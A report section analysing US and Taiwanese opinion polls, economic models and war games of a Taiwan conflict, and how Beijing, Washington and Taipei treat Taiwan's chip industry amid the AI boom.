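Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In a November 2026 poll for a website run by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, 1,800 voters chose among several responses to an attack. Direct defence by US forces drew 11%, military aid 35%, and diplomatic and economic measures alone 31%, according to Sing Tao Daily's *美國最新民調：僅一成民眾支持出兵防衛台灣* (2026). The Chicago Council, by contrast, asked about each measure separately, so the same person could support both weapons and troops.

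A few weeks later, the annual Reagan survey got a far higher figure by asking whether the United States should be willing to use force for Taiwan. SETN's *73%美國民意挺武力護台 美議員：台灣抗敵意志是關鍵* (2026) reported 73%, while Epoch Times Taiwan's *美民調：7成支持必要時動武保台* (2026) reported 70%. Agreeing that the country should be willing to use force does not commit a respondent to supporting a particular war.

The table also includes the latest Chicago Council survey, from Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*.

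| Source | Survey | What the question proposed | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan Institute | May–June 2025 | Military actions after an invasion or blockade | 70%, then 78% after hearing reasons |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | July 2025 | Using the US Navy to break a blockade | 47% |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs | July 2025 | Sending US troops to Taiwan after an invasion | 43% |
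| Bloomberg Government | Late 2025 | Committing US forces to Taiwan's defence | 60% |
| Kafura | July 2026 | Using US troops after an invasion | 38% |
| Sing Tao Daily | November 2026 | Direct defence by US forces, as one of several options | 11% |
| SETN and Epoch Times Taiwan | Late 2026 | Being willing to use force for Taiwan | 73% or 70% |

Offering an "unsure" option can also reduce measured support. Kafura, Jin and colleagues report in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* that 38% of Americans in 2025 supported a commitment to defend Taiwan, fewer than the 43% who would have sent troops. On that question and others about Taiwan policy, at least four in ten chose "not sure". Without that option, people who have hardly thought about the subject may give answers that look firm.

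Changes within one survey series are more reliable than comparisons between pollsters. In the Chicago Council's surveys, support for using US troops was 52% in 2021, 36% in 2024, 43% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The 2021 figure came during a worldwide chip shortage, which fits the experiments by Lin and colleagues. But support has been lower since, even though American companies have come to depend far more on Taiwan for AI chips. Americans' views of China also changed. Kafura found that they felt warmer towards China in 2026 than in 2024, and that fewer saw its territorial ambitions as a critical threat than in 2022. The AI boom may have kept support from falling further, but it has not produced a visible rise.

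### What Taiwanese people expect

In a February 2025 poll reported by the Taipei Times, 62.5% of Taiwanese respondents agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that would prompt military intervention by the United States and other Western countries, while 30.8% disagreed. The Foundation for the People, chaired by the KMT politician Johnny Chiang, recruited the 1,042 participants through Facebook. It adjusted the results to match the population, but this cannot fully correct for differences between people who answer Facebook polls and people who do not.

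The question also combined two beliefs, that other countries would intervene and that chips would be the reason, so someone who expected American help because of Taiwan's location could not answer it accurately. A telephone survey of 1,298 randomly selected people in August 2025 asked about American help but not the reason for it. Kafura and colleagues report that 51% expected the United States to send troops after an invasion, and 41% expected its navy to break a blockade. More people may therefore believe that chips protect Taiwan than expect American troops, although "military intervention" could also mean less than sending troops.

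Taiwanese confidence in American military support also depends on who is president of the United States. In Wu's surveys, the share of respondents who believed the United States would defend Taiwan with force fell by about ten percentage points after Donald Trump's election, though more than half still expected it. APARC also reports a sharp split over TSMC's investment in the United States, which some people think strengthens ties with Washington and others fear weakens the silicon shield. Opposition to giving away the most advanced technology is much broader. In the Foundation for the People's poll, 84.8% opposed transferring TSMC's 2-nanometre process to the United States if Trump demanded it.

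### AI in the 2026 polls

Americans worry about AI, but pollsters have mostly asked about it separately from Taiwan. In the Ronald Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), 75% of respondents were concerned that China might develop more advanced AI than the United States, and 74% that it might try to take Taiwan by force. Two-thirds said Taiwan's security mattered to American security and prosperity. The survey had no question about military intervention, as Focus Taiwan points out.

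No published poll seems to have asked Americans whether AI is a reason to defend Taiwan. The chip reason in the 2025 Reagan survey mentioned computers, cars and mobile phones, so the answers may not apply to processors in data centres. Mentioning AI could make the argument more persuasive to people who fear falling behind China and less persuasive to people who dislike AI and see its chips as a concern of large technology companies. An experiment could test this at fairly low cost by giving one group the Reagan wording and another a version about AI.

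The 2026 survey tested support for a trade deal in which the United States would ease limits on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earth minerals and larger purchases of American farm products. Support was 48%, with 44% opposed. Many Americans can therefore worry about Chinese AI and still accept a deal that might help it.

### From public opinion to decisions in Washington and Beijing

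Singer cites research finding that elected leaders respond to public opinion, both because voters choose leaders who share their views and because leaders want to keep voters' support. But a president can go to war without overwhelming approval. The Ronald Reagan Institute found in June 2026 that 54% of Americans approved of that year's military action against Iran and 45% disapproved.

A president facing a crisis over Taiwan would also have military advice and intelligence that poll respondents lack, and might have to decide within hours. Public opinion could then change quickly in response to the president's explanation, the first American casualties or empty shop shelves. Peacetime polls are probably better evidence of how hard it would be to sustain a war than of whether a president would start fighting.

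Chinese state media cite the same polls selectively. In December 2026 the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, published Yang (2026), *美民调戳破台当局“协防”谎言*, which used the Chicago Council's 38% to accuse Taiwan's government of misleading its people about American help. The article also cited another poll, in which 67% of Americans considered avoiding military conflict with China an extremely important goal. It quoted the US defence secretary's speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum but left out the Reagan survey released for the same event, which found much higher support for using force.

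The article is evidence of what Beijing wants people to believe about American resolve, but Chinese military planners have long prepared for American intervention and may privately give the same polls little weight.

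## Economic models and war games of a lost chip supply

Economists have used models to estimate what a war over Taiwan would cost, and military analysts have used war games to study how it would probably go. Both questions would matter to a president deciding whether to fight for Taiwan. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that American officials have already warned executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm in secret briefings that a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan.

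### Bloomberg's $10.6 trillion estimate

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed recent estimate in February 2026, putting the first-year cost of a US–China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion (reprinted by Insurance Journal, 2026). The table shows the estimated fall in each economy's GDP after one year.

| Scenario | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% |
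| Full blockade for a year, without war | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |

The 40% for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars, but the other figures come from modelling the damage from lost chips, lost trade and financial turmoil.

Bloomberg's model starts with the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, which would cut the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips by 62% and for less advanced ones by 31%. Bloomberg then assumes that manufacturers cut production roughly in line with their chip supply, because a product cannot ship without an essential part. In a blockade, output of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics falls by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and shipping problems and export controls disrupt factories elsewhere. Outside China, output then falls by 75% for advanced electronics and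 65% for cars and home electronics. Chinese manufacturers lose only 30% of their output because they keep China's own chips.

Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, a little over 5% of world output. If they cut production by 30–60%, the direct loss would be about 1.6–3.2% of world output. Bloomberg's total for a blockade is higher because these industries would also buy less from their suppliers, and because it includes tariffs and market losses.

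Bloomberg assumes that a war would end all trade between the United States and China, damage shipping in East Asia and lead American allies to put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. It also assumes a jump in market volatility similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

### How much of the loss comes from chips

Bloomberg attributes the blockade losses mostly to chips, without giving a percentage. *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, in The Asia Business Daily, breaks down the war scenario for South Korea. Chips account for 15.5 percentage points of the 23% loss, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5. The proportions for the United States and China could be quite different, since South Korea depends unusually heavily on making electronics.

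Even for South Korea, a secure chip supply would save less than 15.5% of GDP, because when an industry faces both a chip shortage and a loss of export markets, Bloomberg counts only the larger loss. If Korean carmakers had all the chips they needed, many would still lose customers, and that loss would then appear in the total.

China would lose a larger share of its economy than the United States in both scenarios. But a war would cost each country about $2 trillion, because the American economy is about 50% larger than China's. Together they would bear roughly two-fifths of the world's loss. Much of the rest would fall on countries with no say in whether the war began, such as Japan, which would lose 14.7% of its GDP, and those in the European Union, which would lose 10.9%.

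The blockade figures also weaken the case for China to attack Taiwan to slow American AI by cutting off its chips. Bloomberg finds that in a blockade China would lose almost three times as large a share of its GDP as the United States would, with much of China's loss in industries that make products such as phones, computers and cars.

Other estimates vary widely, mostly because they describe different events. Cancian (2025) reviews several of them in *Lights Out?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade without lethal force would cost at least $2 trillion, or about 2% of world output. RAND's 2016 study of a severe, year-long war found American and Chinese losses about 50% higher than Bloomberg did in 2024. From this, Cancian infers that the world might lose as much as 15% of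 its output. Bloomberg's newer model gives a loss of more than 15% if every industry that depends on chips shuts down completely.

### AI in the estimates

The AI boom has had surprisingly little effect on Bloomberg's total. Its January 2024 estimate, which The Columbian reprinted as *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, was only slightly lower. TSMC's 20 largest customers then had a combined market value of about $7.4 trillion, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. By February 2026, the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion.

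The 2026 model uses trade data from 2022 and chip capacity data from 2024, and it mainly measures lost manufacturing. If nobody can build a server, the model counts the missing server but largely leaves out the AI work that server would have done.

The model also treats advanced chips as a single group, although AI chips depend more on Taiwan than the average advanced chip does. Bloomberg's estimates show how much losses could vary by product. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales because it has no other source for the processors. Revenue from personal computers would fall by only 30–40%, partly because Intel, which has most of that market, could fill some of the gap. Bloomberg gives no such figure for AI servers, but their losses would probably be closer to the iPhone's.

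AI services could keep running on chips already installed, but investors would probably react at once, because they have paid for years of expected growth. Bloomberg says a market crash and a slump in AI investment could make the American loss larger than 6.6%. Its estimate also leaves out the critical minerals and magnets that China would probably stop exporting.

Some of Bloomberg's other assumptions may make its total too high. Companies could draw on stockpiles or save scarce chips for their most valuable products. Bloomberg also models a full year of fighting, although it thinks a few months is plausible. But damaged chip factories would stay shut long after a ceasefire, and a first-year estimate leaves out those later losses.

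Raymond Greene, who heads the unofficial American embassy in Taipei, said in September that a conflict could cost more than the Second World War, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026). The comparison is hard to check because it depends on how one values destroyed cities and lost lives, which GDP does not measure.

### The invasion games

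Economic models start from the loss of chips, while war games can show how that loss might happen. In a war game, players give orders for each side and a set of rules determines the results. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for CSIS and reported the results in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). They set the game in 2026 and used only unclassified information, according to slides published by the House Select Committee on China.

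According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, three runs of the CSIS war game used the same base case, and the other 21 changed some of its assumptions. One base-case assumption was that Chinese landing forces were as skilled as American ones late in the Second World War. Fixed rules, not an umpire's opinion, decided matters such as whether a ship could shoot down an incoming missile.

In most scenarios of the war game *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated a Chinese invasion, and Taiwan kept its autonomy. But victory cost the American side tens of thousands of military personnel, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Taiwan was left with a damaged economy and no electricity or basic services, according to DIGITIMES. Richard Chen, a retired admiral who once commanded Taiwan's navy, told DIGITIMES that the game concentrated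 on the military side and left out industry and energy.

Chen's criticism limits what the game can show about chips, but the loss of electricity alone would stop the factories. The result therefore supports the view that the United States could win a war over Taiwan and still lose its chip supply.

### The blockade games

For the 2025 study, CSIS ran 26 games of a blockade set in 2028. In 21 of them, the organisers fixed how much force each side could use and played out 20 weeks. China's options ranged from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on Taiwan, American forces and Japan. The other side's ranged from Taiwanese forces staying close to home to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the remaining five, players could escalate as they liked over five weeks.

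The game's rules determined which merchant ships were available, how much cargo reached Taiwan and how the deliveries affected its economy. Natural gas ran out after about 10 days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks. Taiwan could defeat a blockade by the Chinese coast guard and maritime militia, but Chinese submarines and mines sank 40% of the ships heading for the island when the United States did not intervene. American-led convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with huge losses.

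Loss of electricity was the main threat to chipmaking. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian estimates that an airlift might sustain only 20% of normal electricity production, even with 860 flights a day and no serious Chinese attack on them. Defense News reports in *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, would stop at that level.

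At the highest level of force, China could also bomb the power system. Under the rules, each ton of bombs destroyed 8.2 megawatts of capacity, and Taiwan could repair 1,738 megawatts a week, so about 212 tons a week would cancel out the repairs. If Taiwan strengthened its power system beforehand, each ton did half as much damage and repairs went twice as fast, so China would need about 848 tons a week.

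These figures describe power for the whole island, and the government could give chip factories more than their usual share. The analysts Singleton and Montgomery estimate that cutting off energy shipments could halve Taiwan's electricity within weeks, Fox News reports. They expect leaders would then have to choose between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. If the government chose the chipmakers, some production might survive at half the island's normal power, but probably not at a fifth.

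### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

A quarantine is more limited than a blockade. China might announce that its coast guard was enforcing customs law, then inspect ships bound for Taiwan and turn some away. It could do this without firing a shot or admitting to an act of war.

Even this could stop most shipping. The experts Cancian interviewed all thought commercial lines would obey Chinese notices to stay away or submit to inspection. Nearly all shipping charters also have a clause that ends insurance cover in the affected area if major powers such as the United States and China start fighting.

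The three actions would affect the chip supply at different speeds. The times in the table are approximate because they combine the CSIS fuel estimates with Bloomberg's description of each scenario.

| Action | When chip exports would stop | When production would stop | Restarting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Almost at once | Within days if power fails or staff cannot work | Possibly years if factories are damaged |
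| Full air and sea blockade | Almost at once | Within weeks, as fuel and materials run short | Months if the factories have stood idle |
| Quarantine | Perhaps not at all | Weeks or months, if fuel ships stay away | Fairly quickly if it ends before a shutdown |

Chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. If China stopped only ships, finished chips could keep leaving Taiwan until the factories ran short of power or materials. If it also stopped aircraft, exports would end at once, and Bloomberg expects chip stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks.

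A quarantine also gives China more control over who loses chips. In the mildest CSIS scenario, trade between Taiwan and the mainland continues as normal. Chinese inspectors could in principle let through chips for Chinese companies and hold back those for American data centres. That would suit a government trying to slow American AI better than an invasion would, but Taiwan could respond by refusing to sell chips to China.

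A wider blockade would also disrupt China's own shipping. IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) summarises a CSIS finding that about $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, including a third of the country's imports. Sending goods from Guangzhou in the south to Tianjin in the north can cost three times as much by land as by sea.

### Games and scenarios about control of the chips

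In other exercises, China tries to gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without invading. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* describes one run by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. The Chinese team bought shares in TSMC and ASML for better access to chips. It used military force only alongside other measures or to distract from its long-term strategy. The American team tried to persuade Taiwan to share technology and build advanced factories abroad, but the talks failed and relations suffered. Real negotiations have gone better, as TSMC's plans for Arizona show.

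The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which China closes off areas around Taiwan for military exercises until food and fuel run low. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese state-backed investors offer to buy 51% of the company. The fall cuts the price of that stake from about $357 billion to $153 billion. The scenario's weak point is that a Chinese-owned TSMC, like a captured one, could lose its foreign suppliers and customers.

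Players' reasons for attacking Taiwan depend heavily on the design of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put their players in an AI race, and China sometimes invaded over computing power. In the five CSIS games with free escalation, the organisers told the Chinese team to achieve unification with the least damage to its own forces and Taiwan's economy. Destroying the chip industry to hurt the United States would have violated those instructions, so the CSIS games give little evidence about whether China would attack for that reason.

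### The chance of war

Neither the economic models nor the war games can show how likely a war is. Each CSIS game began after China had decided to act. Two of the five free games ended in general war, but a real blockade would not necessarily have a 40% chance of ending that way, because five games are a small sample and the players did not face real consequences.

Such games can show a plausible sequence of events. In most of the free games, teams that were reluctant to escalate still answered each apparent escalation with a small one of their own. The games also reveal practical problems, such as the early loss of natural gas, that would matter in almost any blockade.

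Estimates of probability come from expert judgement instead. Bloomberg gives war a low probability over the next five years and a blockade a very low one. In an Atlantic Council survey that Cancian cites, 65% of experts expected a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. In 2024, CSIS asked experts what China would do if it tried to force unification within five years, and 89% of the Taiwanese experts and 64% of the American ones thought a blockade was likely. Because they were assuming that China had already chosen force, their answers do not contradict Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade.

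The expected cost of a war depends heavily on its probability. Bloomberg's estimate implies an average loss of $106 billion a year if the annual chance of war is 1%, but $10.6 billion if it is 0.1%.

*Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) calculates an average of only $0.9 billion a year for the Taiwan Strait. It studies the strait as a shipping route, which most ships could avoid by a fairly short detour, so the figure does not include a halt in Taiwanese chipmaking. It bases the chance of conflict on the record of military disputes from 1974 to 2014. There was no war over Taiwan in those years, so the record is weak evidence of the chance of one now.

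### Whether shared losses are a reason to talk

Bloomberg's 2024 report concluded that the huge cost of a war gives everyone a strong incentive to avoid one. This is probably true. Even if the 2026 estimate were double the real figure, a war would still cost the United States and China about $1 trillion each in the first year.

Shared losses can also encourage threats. If each government believes the other cannot bear the losses from a war, each may expect the other to back down. Cancian points out that Beijing would have studied the economic effects before starting a blockade and would go ahead only if it was willing to bear them. The prospect of large losses may therefore deter a blockade without making one easier to end.

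The CSIS games moved towards war in small steps, which is a good reason for the US and Chinese governments to keep a direct line open. Officials could use it to explain a coast guard operation as well as an AI accident. Cancian also recommends preparing offers in advance that would let China lift a blockade and claim success without winning real concessions. Preparing them would be useful even if the two governments could not agree on Taiwan's status.

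Fear of losing Taiwan's chips gives the United States and China a stronger reason to manage crises together than to limit AI development. They would lose the chips in a war whether or not they had discussed the dangers of advanced models, and they could try to prevent that war without discussing AI at all. An agreement on AI would need its own reasons, such as a shared fear of accidents or misuse.

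## What Beijing, Washington and Taipei say and do about the chips

The economic models estimate the cost of losing Taiwan's chips, but that cost affects policy only if leaders consider it. Outsiders have to infer what leaders think from their statements and decisions. Statements are weak evidence because almost everyone who speaks publicly about Taiwan wants to influence someone. Templeman points out that Beijing has reason to exaggerate how urgent unification is and how much it would sacrifice for it. Decisions that cost a government money or its companies sales are better evidence of what it wants.

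### Chinese writing on TSMC

In 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist at a think tank under China's state planning agency, said that China "must seize TSMC". Chen did not speak for the government, and proposed this as a response to Western sanctions, not as a reason to start a war. In the same speech, Chen complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States, so Chen already saw reshoring as a threat to China.

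State media more often use the chips to criticise Taiwan's government. In June 2026 Taipei was considering wider limits on AI chip sales to the mainland as part of its trade talks with Washington. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) quoted a mainland expert who accused the governing party of offering the chip industry to the United States as a "certificate of loyalty". The expert warned that Taiwan could go from a "high-tech island" to a "hollowed-out island". These comments are aimed at Taiwanese voters and are poor evidence of what Beijing would do with the factories, but they suggest that Beijing sees some advantage in posing as the industry's defender.

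China's laws are better evidence of its position than its newspapers, because leaders would find it embarrassing to ignore a law. The 2005 Anti-Secession Law sets out when Beijing may use force against Taiwan, and none of its conditions concerns trade or technology. That supports the view that chips are irrelevant to China's claim. But the law is too old to show whether today's leaders also consider AI when they think about timing.

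### The proposed ban on foreign foundries

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had asked companies about a possible ban on using foreign foundries for advanced chips. The report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*, relied on two people familiar with the talks. Sending a design to a foreign factory is a form of technology export, so the ministry could restrict it by adding chip designs to its list of controlled technologies. A ban would have guaranteed orders for SMIC and helped pay for its research. It would also have left Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese designers with worse chips than TSMC could make for them.

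The proposal was at an early stage. According to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, regulators were still weighing the industry's comments. The Standard also lists Qualcomm among the foreign chipmakers the ban would cover, although Qualcomm has foundries make its processors. Either the proposal was still vague or the news coverage left out part of it.

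The measures Beijing published afterwards were much milder. Shilov's *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties* (2026) reports that new rules in August against copied chip designs left Chinese companies free to use TSMC and Samsung. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft of the revised export list. It would add 40 technologies, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the other 26, which would require an export licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies include the design technology for AI chips with stacked or side-by-side dies.

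Even that restriction has a large exception for companies that have chips made abroad. In a published interview about the draft, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said these companies would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they applied, so the draft does not bar Chinese companies from using foreign foundries. The same exception covers Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad. The draft may still change, since the two ministries' notice allowed public comments until 15 November.

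The spokesperson said the ministries had consulted the main companies beforehand. Alibaba and ByteDance had an obvious reason to object to losing access to TSMC, so their objections may have stopped the ban. Or the ban may never have had much support inside the ministry.

The draft would still make a later ban easier. A licensing system lets officials see who is sending which technology abroad, and they can later make automatic licences discretionary. Until the new list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

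Several arguments about China's intentions depend on the ban. The July report made Beijing seem in no hurry about AI, but the October draft suggests that it wanted its AI companies to keep using TSMC for as long as they could. The draft is consistent with Beijing being in a hurry about AI, but doesn't show that it is.

The draft is also slight evidence that Beijing is not planning an early attack. A government that expected to cut off Taiwan's factories within a year or two would want its own companies to stop relying on them first. But an abrupt order to leave TSMC might have revealed such a plan, so the lack of an order is not very reassuring.

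### Washington closes the route

A month later, the United States did much of what the Chinese ban would have done. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that, before a Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November, TSMC could check the computing power of designs from certain Chinese customers and make those that fell outside American controls without a separate licence. Now it has to presume that the controls cover these customers' advanced chips.

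TSMC responded by halting affected orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence. It will generally offer these customers only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. It also checks parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes to stop Chinese designers from ordering through subsidiaries in Singapore or Taipei. The American list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese companies, but none from mainland China.

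Chinese AI chip designers were clearly still using Taiwanese chipmaking before the rule, and American policy pushed them further away from it. One of AsiaOne's sources said that some had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day before the rule. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, similarly reported that several had still been using TSMC and Samsung. Neither report gives volumes.

Caixin expects the rule to hurt Chinese companies that develop AI models and to help Chinese chipmakers and equipment suppliers. Beijing therefore gets the industrial benefit of a ban without imposing one on its own companies. From now on, a fall in Chinese orders at TSMC will be poor evidence of what Beijing prefers.

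The rule weakens deterrence because it reduces what China would lose by attacking Taiwan. American officials either thought that keeping advanced chips from China mattered more or did not consider this effect, and the published accounts of the rule don't make clear which.

### Does a claim of sovereignty rule out denial?

In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao argues that the AI race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. She writes that China wanted Taiwan long before large language models and would want it regardless of the economic benefit, while the United States needs the island more with each generation of AI hardware. She adds that if Xi Jinping were after the chip factories, it would make no sense for China to wean its AI industry off them.

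Her conclusion is probably right, but one of her arguments for it has weakened. She wrote in September, when the foundry ban still looked like a sign that China was planning to do without Taiwan. The October draft suggests otherwise. A country might also build its own factories and still want those abroad if it was unsure that its own would ever be good enough.

More importantly, her conclusion does not weaken the denial argument, in which China attacks to cut off America's chip supply, not to use the factories itself. If anything, it supports one of that argument's premises, that a halt in Taiwanese production would hurt the United States more than China.

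Templeman's account of China's motive is a harder problem for the denial argument. He writes that the Communist Party justifies its rule partly by claiming to win back land the Qing dynasty ruled, Taiwan included. Above all, it wants others, including the people of Taiwan, to accept its right to govern the island. Bombing Taiwan's most important industry would be unlikely to win that acceptance.

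Beijing also has political reasons to be patient, because it would lose its recent gains in Taiwanese politics if it attacked to slow American AI. President Lai Ching-te won in 2024 with only 40% of the vote, and his party, the DPP, lost its majority in the legislature. The KMT has recovered some of its support, and the youngest adults seem to view the mainland more positively than older people do.

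In 1979 China's leaders chose to tolerate Taiwan's autonomy in order to establish relations with Washington, and China then gained access to the world economy. Its trade surplus reached $1.2 trillion in 2025. Templeman thinks trade also gives the party a compelling reason not to use force against Taiwan, as long as the United States can credibly threaten to limit the benefits. That threat applies to all of China's exports, so it would still work if China no longer needed Taiwanese chips.

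The one benefit he sees for Beijing is that, if China took control of the industry without much disruption, it could restrict the world's chip supply as it has restricted rare earths. But he doubts that the industry would survive a war. Beijing could therefore gain this power only through a political takeover, which gives it another reason to prefer one.

Denial could still be a motive. Leaders who want Taiwan for reasons of sovereignty still have to decide when to act, and fear of American AI could affect that decision. Templeman's best evidence on timing, the rise in Chinese military activity after 2016, comes from years before the AI boom, so it cannot rule out a motive that appeared later. A better test would be whether activity around Taiwan now increases after major American AI releases or new export controls, or still mainly after political events in Taipei.

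So far, the argument that Beijing might attack Taiwan to deny others its chips comes mostly from American analysts reasoning about Chinese interests. China's 2026 decisions neither confirm nor rule out this possibility, since officials would be unlikely to reveal such a plan in an export list even if they had discussed it.

### Washington wants the chips at home

American officials talk about the dependence mainly as something to end. In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told NewsNation that he had proposed to Taiwan that half of the chips America needs be made in the United States. He reversed the "silicon shield" argument, which holds that Taiwan's chipmaking protects it, by arguing that the United States would struggle to protect Taiwan without its own chip supply. He accepted that the United States would still rely on Taiwan for the other half.

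Lutnick's military argument has some merit, because missiles and aircraft need chips and a war could cut off the supply just when the armed forces had to replace their losses. But the armed forces need far fewer chips than American industry does. Their needs would justify a modest number of secure factories, while a target of half of all chips looks more like industrial policy.

President Trump's remarks about Taiwanese chips have more to do with jobs and trade than with war. He has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, as Voice of America (2026) reports, and during the 2026 midterm campaign he blamed earlier presidents for failing to put tariffs on imported chips. These remarks, which were partly aimed at voters, could mean that he wants the factories back but feels no duty to defend Taiwan, or that he considers them too valuable to lose to China.

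Others in Washington draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same dependence. In *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, published in May 2026 just before Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Benard and Feith objected to treating Taiwan as negotiable, like tariffs, rare earths and fentanyl. They called the island the "factory floor" of American leadership in AI and argued that a country trying to win the AI race cannot let its chief rival control the industry it depends on.

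The next month David Feith, who used to work on technology at the White House National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in AI was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, according to *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026). He added that it would be concerning if Taiwan invested too little in asymmetric defence, the relatively cheap weapons, such as mobile missiles and mines, with which a small force can hold off a large one.

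The prospect of Chinese control of the factories is a strong reason not to trade Taiwan away for the next few years. The argument would need adapting to cover denial, in which the factories stop working and nobody controls them. It also gets weaker with every plant that opens in Arizona, and by the 2030s people who defend Taiwan on these grounds may have lost their best argument. That is a reason to keep making the older arguments about democracy and Taiwan's location. Two commentators warned a president against bargaining over Taiwan, which suggests they thought he might.

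Washington's decisions fit Lutnick's view better than Benard and Feith's. The government has used subsidies, tariffs and a trade agreement to bring factories to the United States, and even its diplomats stress that goal. In November, Voice of America asked the State Department about a Taiwanese article claiming that the United States cannot win the AI race without Taiwan. A spokesperson called Taiwan a leader in several fields and welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona, but the published reply did not repeat the article's claim.

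In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for chips and AI among friendly countries. By November 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Taiwan, which makes the most important product, is listed only as a "Non-Signatory Participant" and supports the principles through a separate joint statement with the United States. This is probably because Washington did not want Taiwan to sign as if it were a state like the others. If so, the United States kept to its usual caution about Taiwan's status even in a project that makes little sense without Taiwan.

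### Taipei tries to be indispensable

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, answered Trump's complaint in a Foreign Affairs article, "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", on 3 November 2026. According to Voice of America's summary, Lin argued that the United States leads in AI models and research but also competes with China in energy, chips, servers and applications. He said the United States needs an advantage at every level to win, and needs Taiwan to get it. He denied that Taiwan had weakened the American chip industry, saying that American companies design the chips, Taiwanese companies make them cheaply and quickly, and both have benefited.

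Lin had made a similar case in June in a newspaper in St Lucia, one of the few countries that recognise Taiwan. In *Why Taiwan Is Critical to the U.S.–China AI Competition*, he wrote that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's AI servers, 60% of its semiconductors and more than 90% of the most advanced chips. These figures are high. The 60% is three times Taiwan's share of world wafer capacity in the 2019 count and makes sense only as a share of the foundry business. The server figure probably includes what Taiwanese companies assemble in other countries. As foreign minister, Lin has good reason to choose the largest numbers available, but his basic claim holds with smaller ones.

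Lin's argument that American AI cannot win without Taiwan is aimed at Washington, but it could also interest Beijing. If he is right, a government that wants American AI to lose has a reason to target Taiwan's chipmaking. Lin presumably judges that the gain in American support outweighs this risk, and Chinese officials already know that Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan.

In a message to both sides at the Computex trade show in June, President Lai said that preserving the political status quo was Taiwan's most responsible contribution to global supply chains. Iannone (2026), in *Taiwan's 'AI shield' needs ASEAN*, read this as an admission that the dependence is mutual, and doubted that Taiwan's role in AI makes it safer. Taiwan had raised its growth forecast for the year to 9.64%. AI servers alone were set to make up two-fifths of its exports, and a handful of American cloud companies decide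 how many of them to buy.

That dependence makes it hard for Taiwan to use the chips as a threat. Withholding them from American customers to get better terms would damage Taiwan's economy and its friendship with the United States, its main protector. Lin has said that he does not want to "weaponise" semiconductors, according to Digital Today's *Taiwan considers sweeping controls on AI chip exports to China*, and these risks make that easy to believe.

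### What Taiwan is willing to move

Taiwan refused the 50–50 split in October 2025, when Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that its negotiators had made no such commitment and would not agree to one. But three months later it signed the trade agreement under which Taiwanese companies are to invest heavily in American chipmaking. Taipei was under threat of tariffs and may not have wanted the factories to go, but the agreement shows that, when forced to choose, the government would give up some of its exclusive position to protect its relations with Washington.

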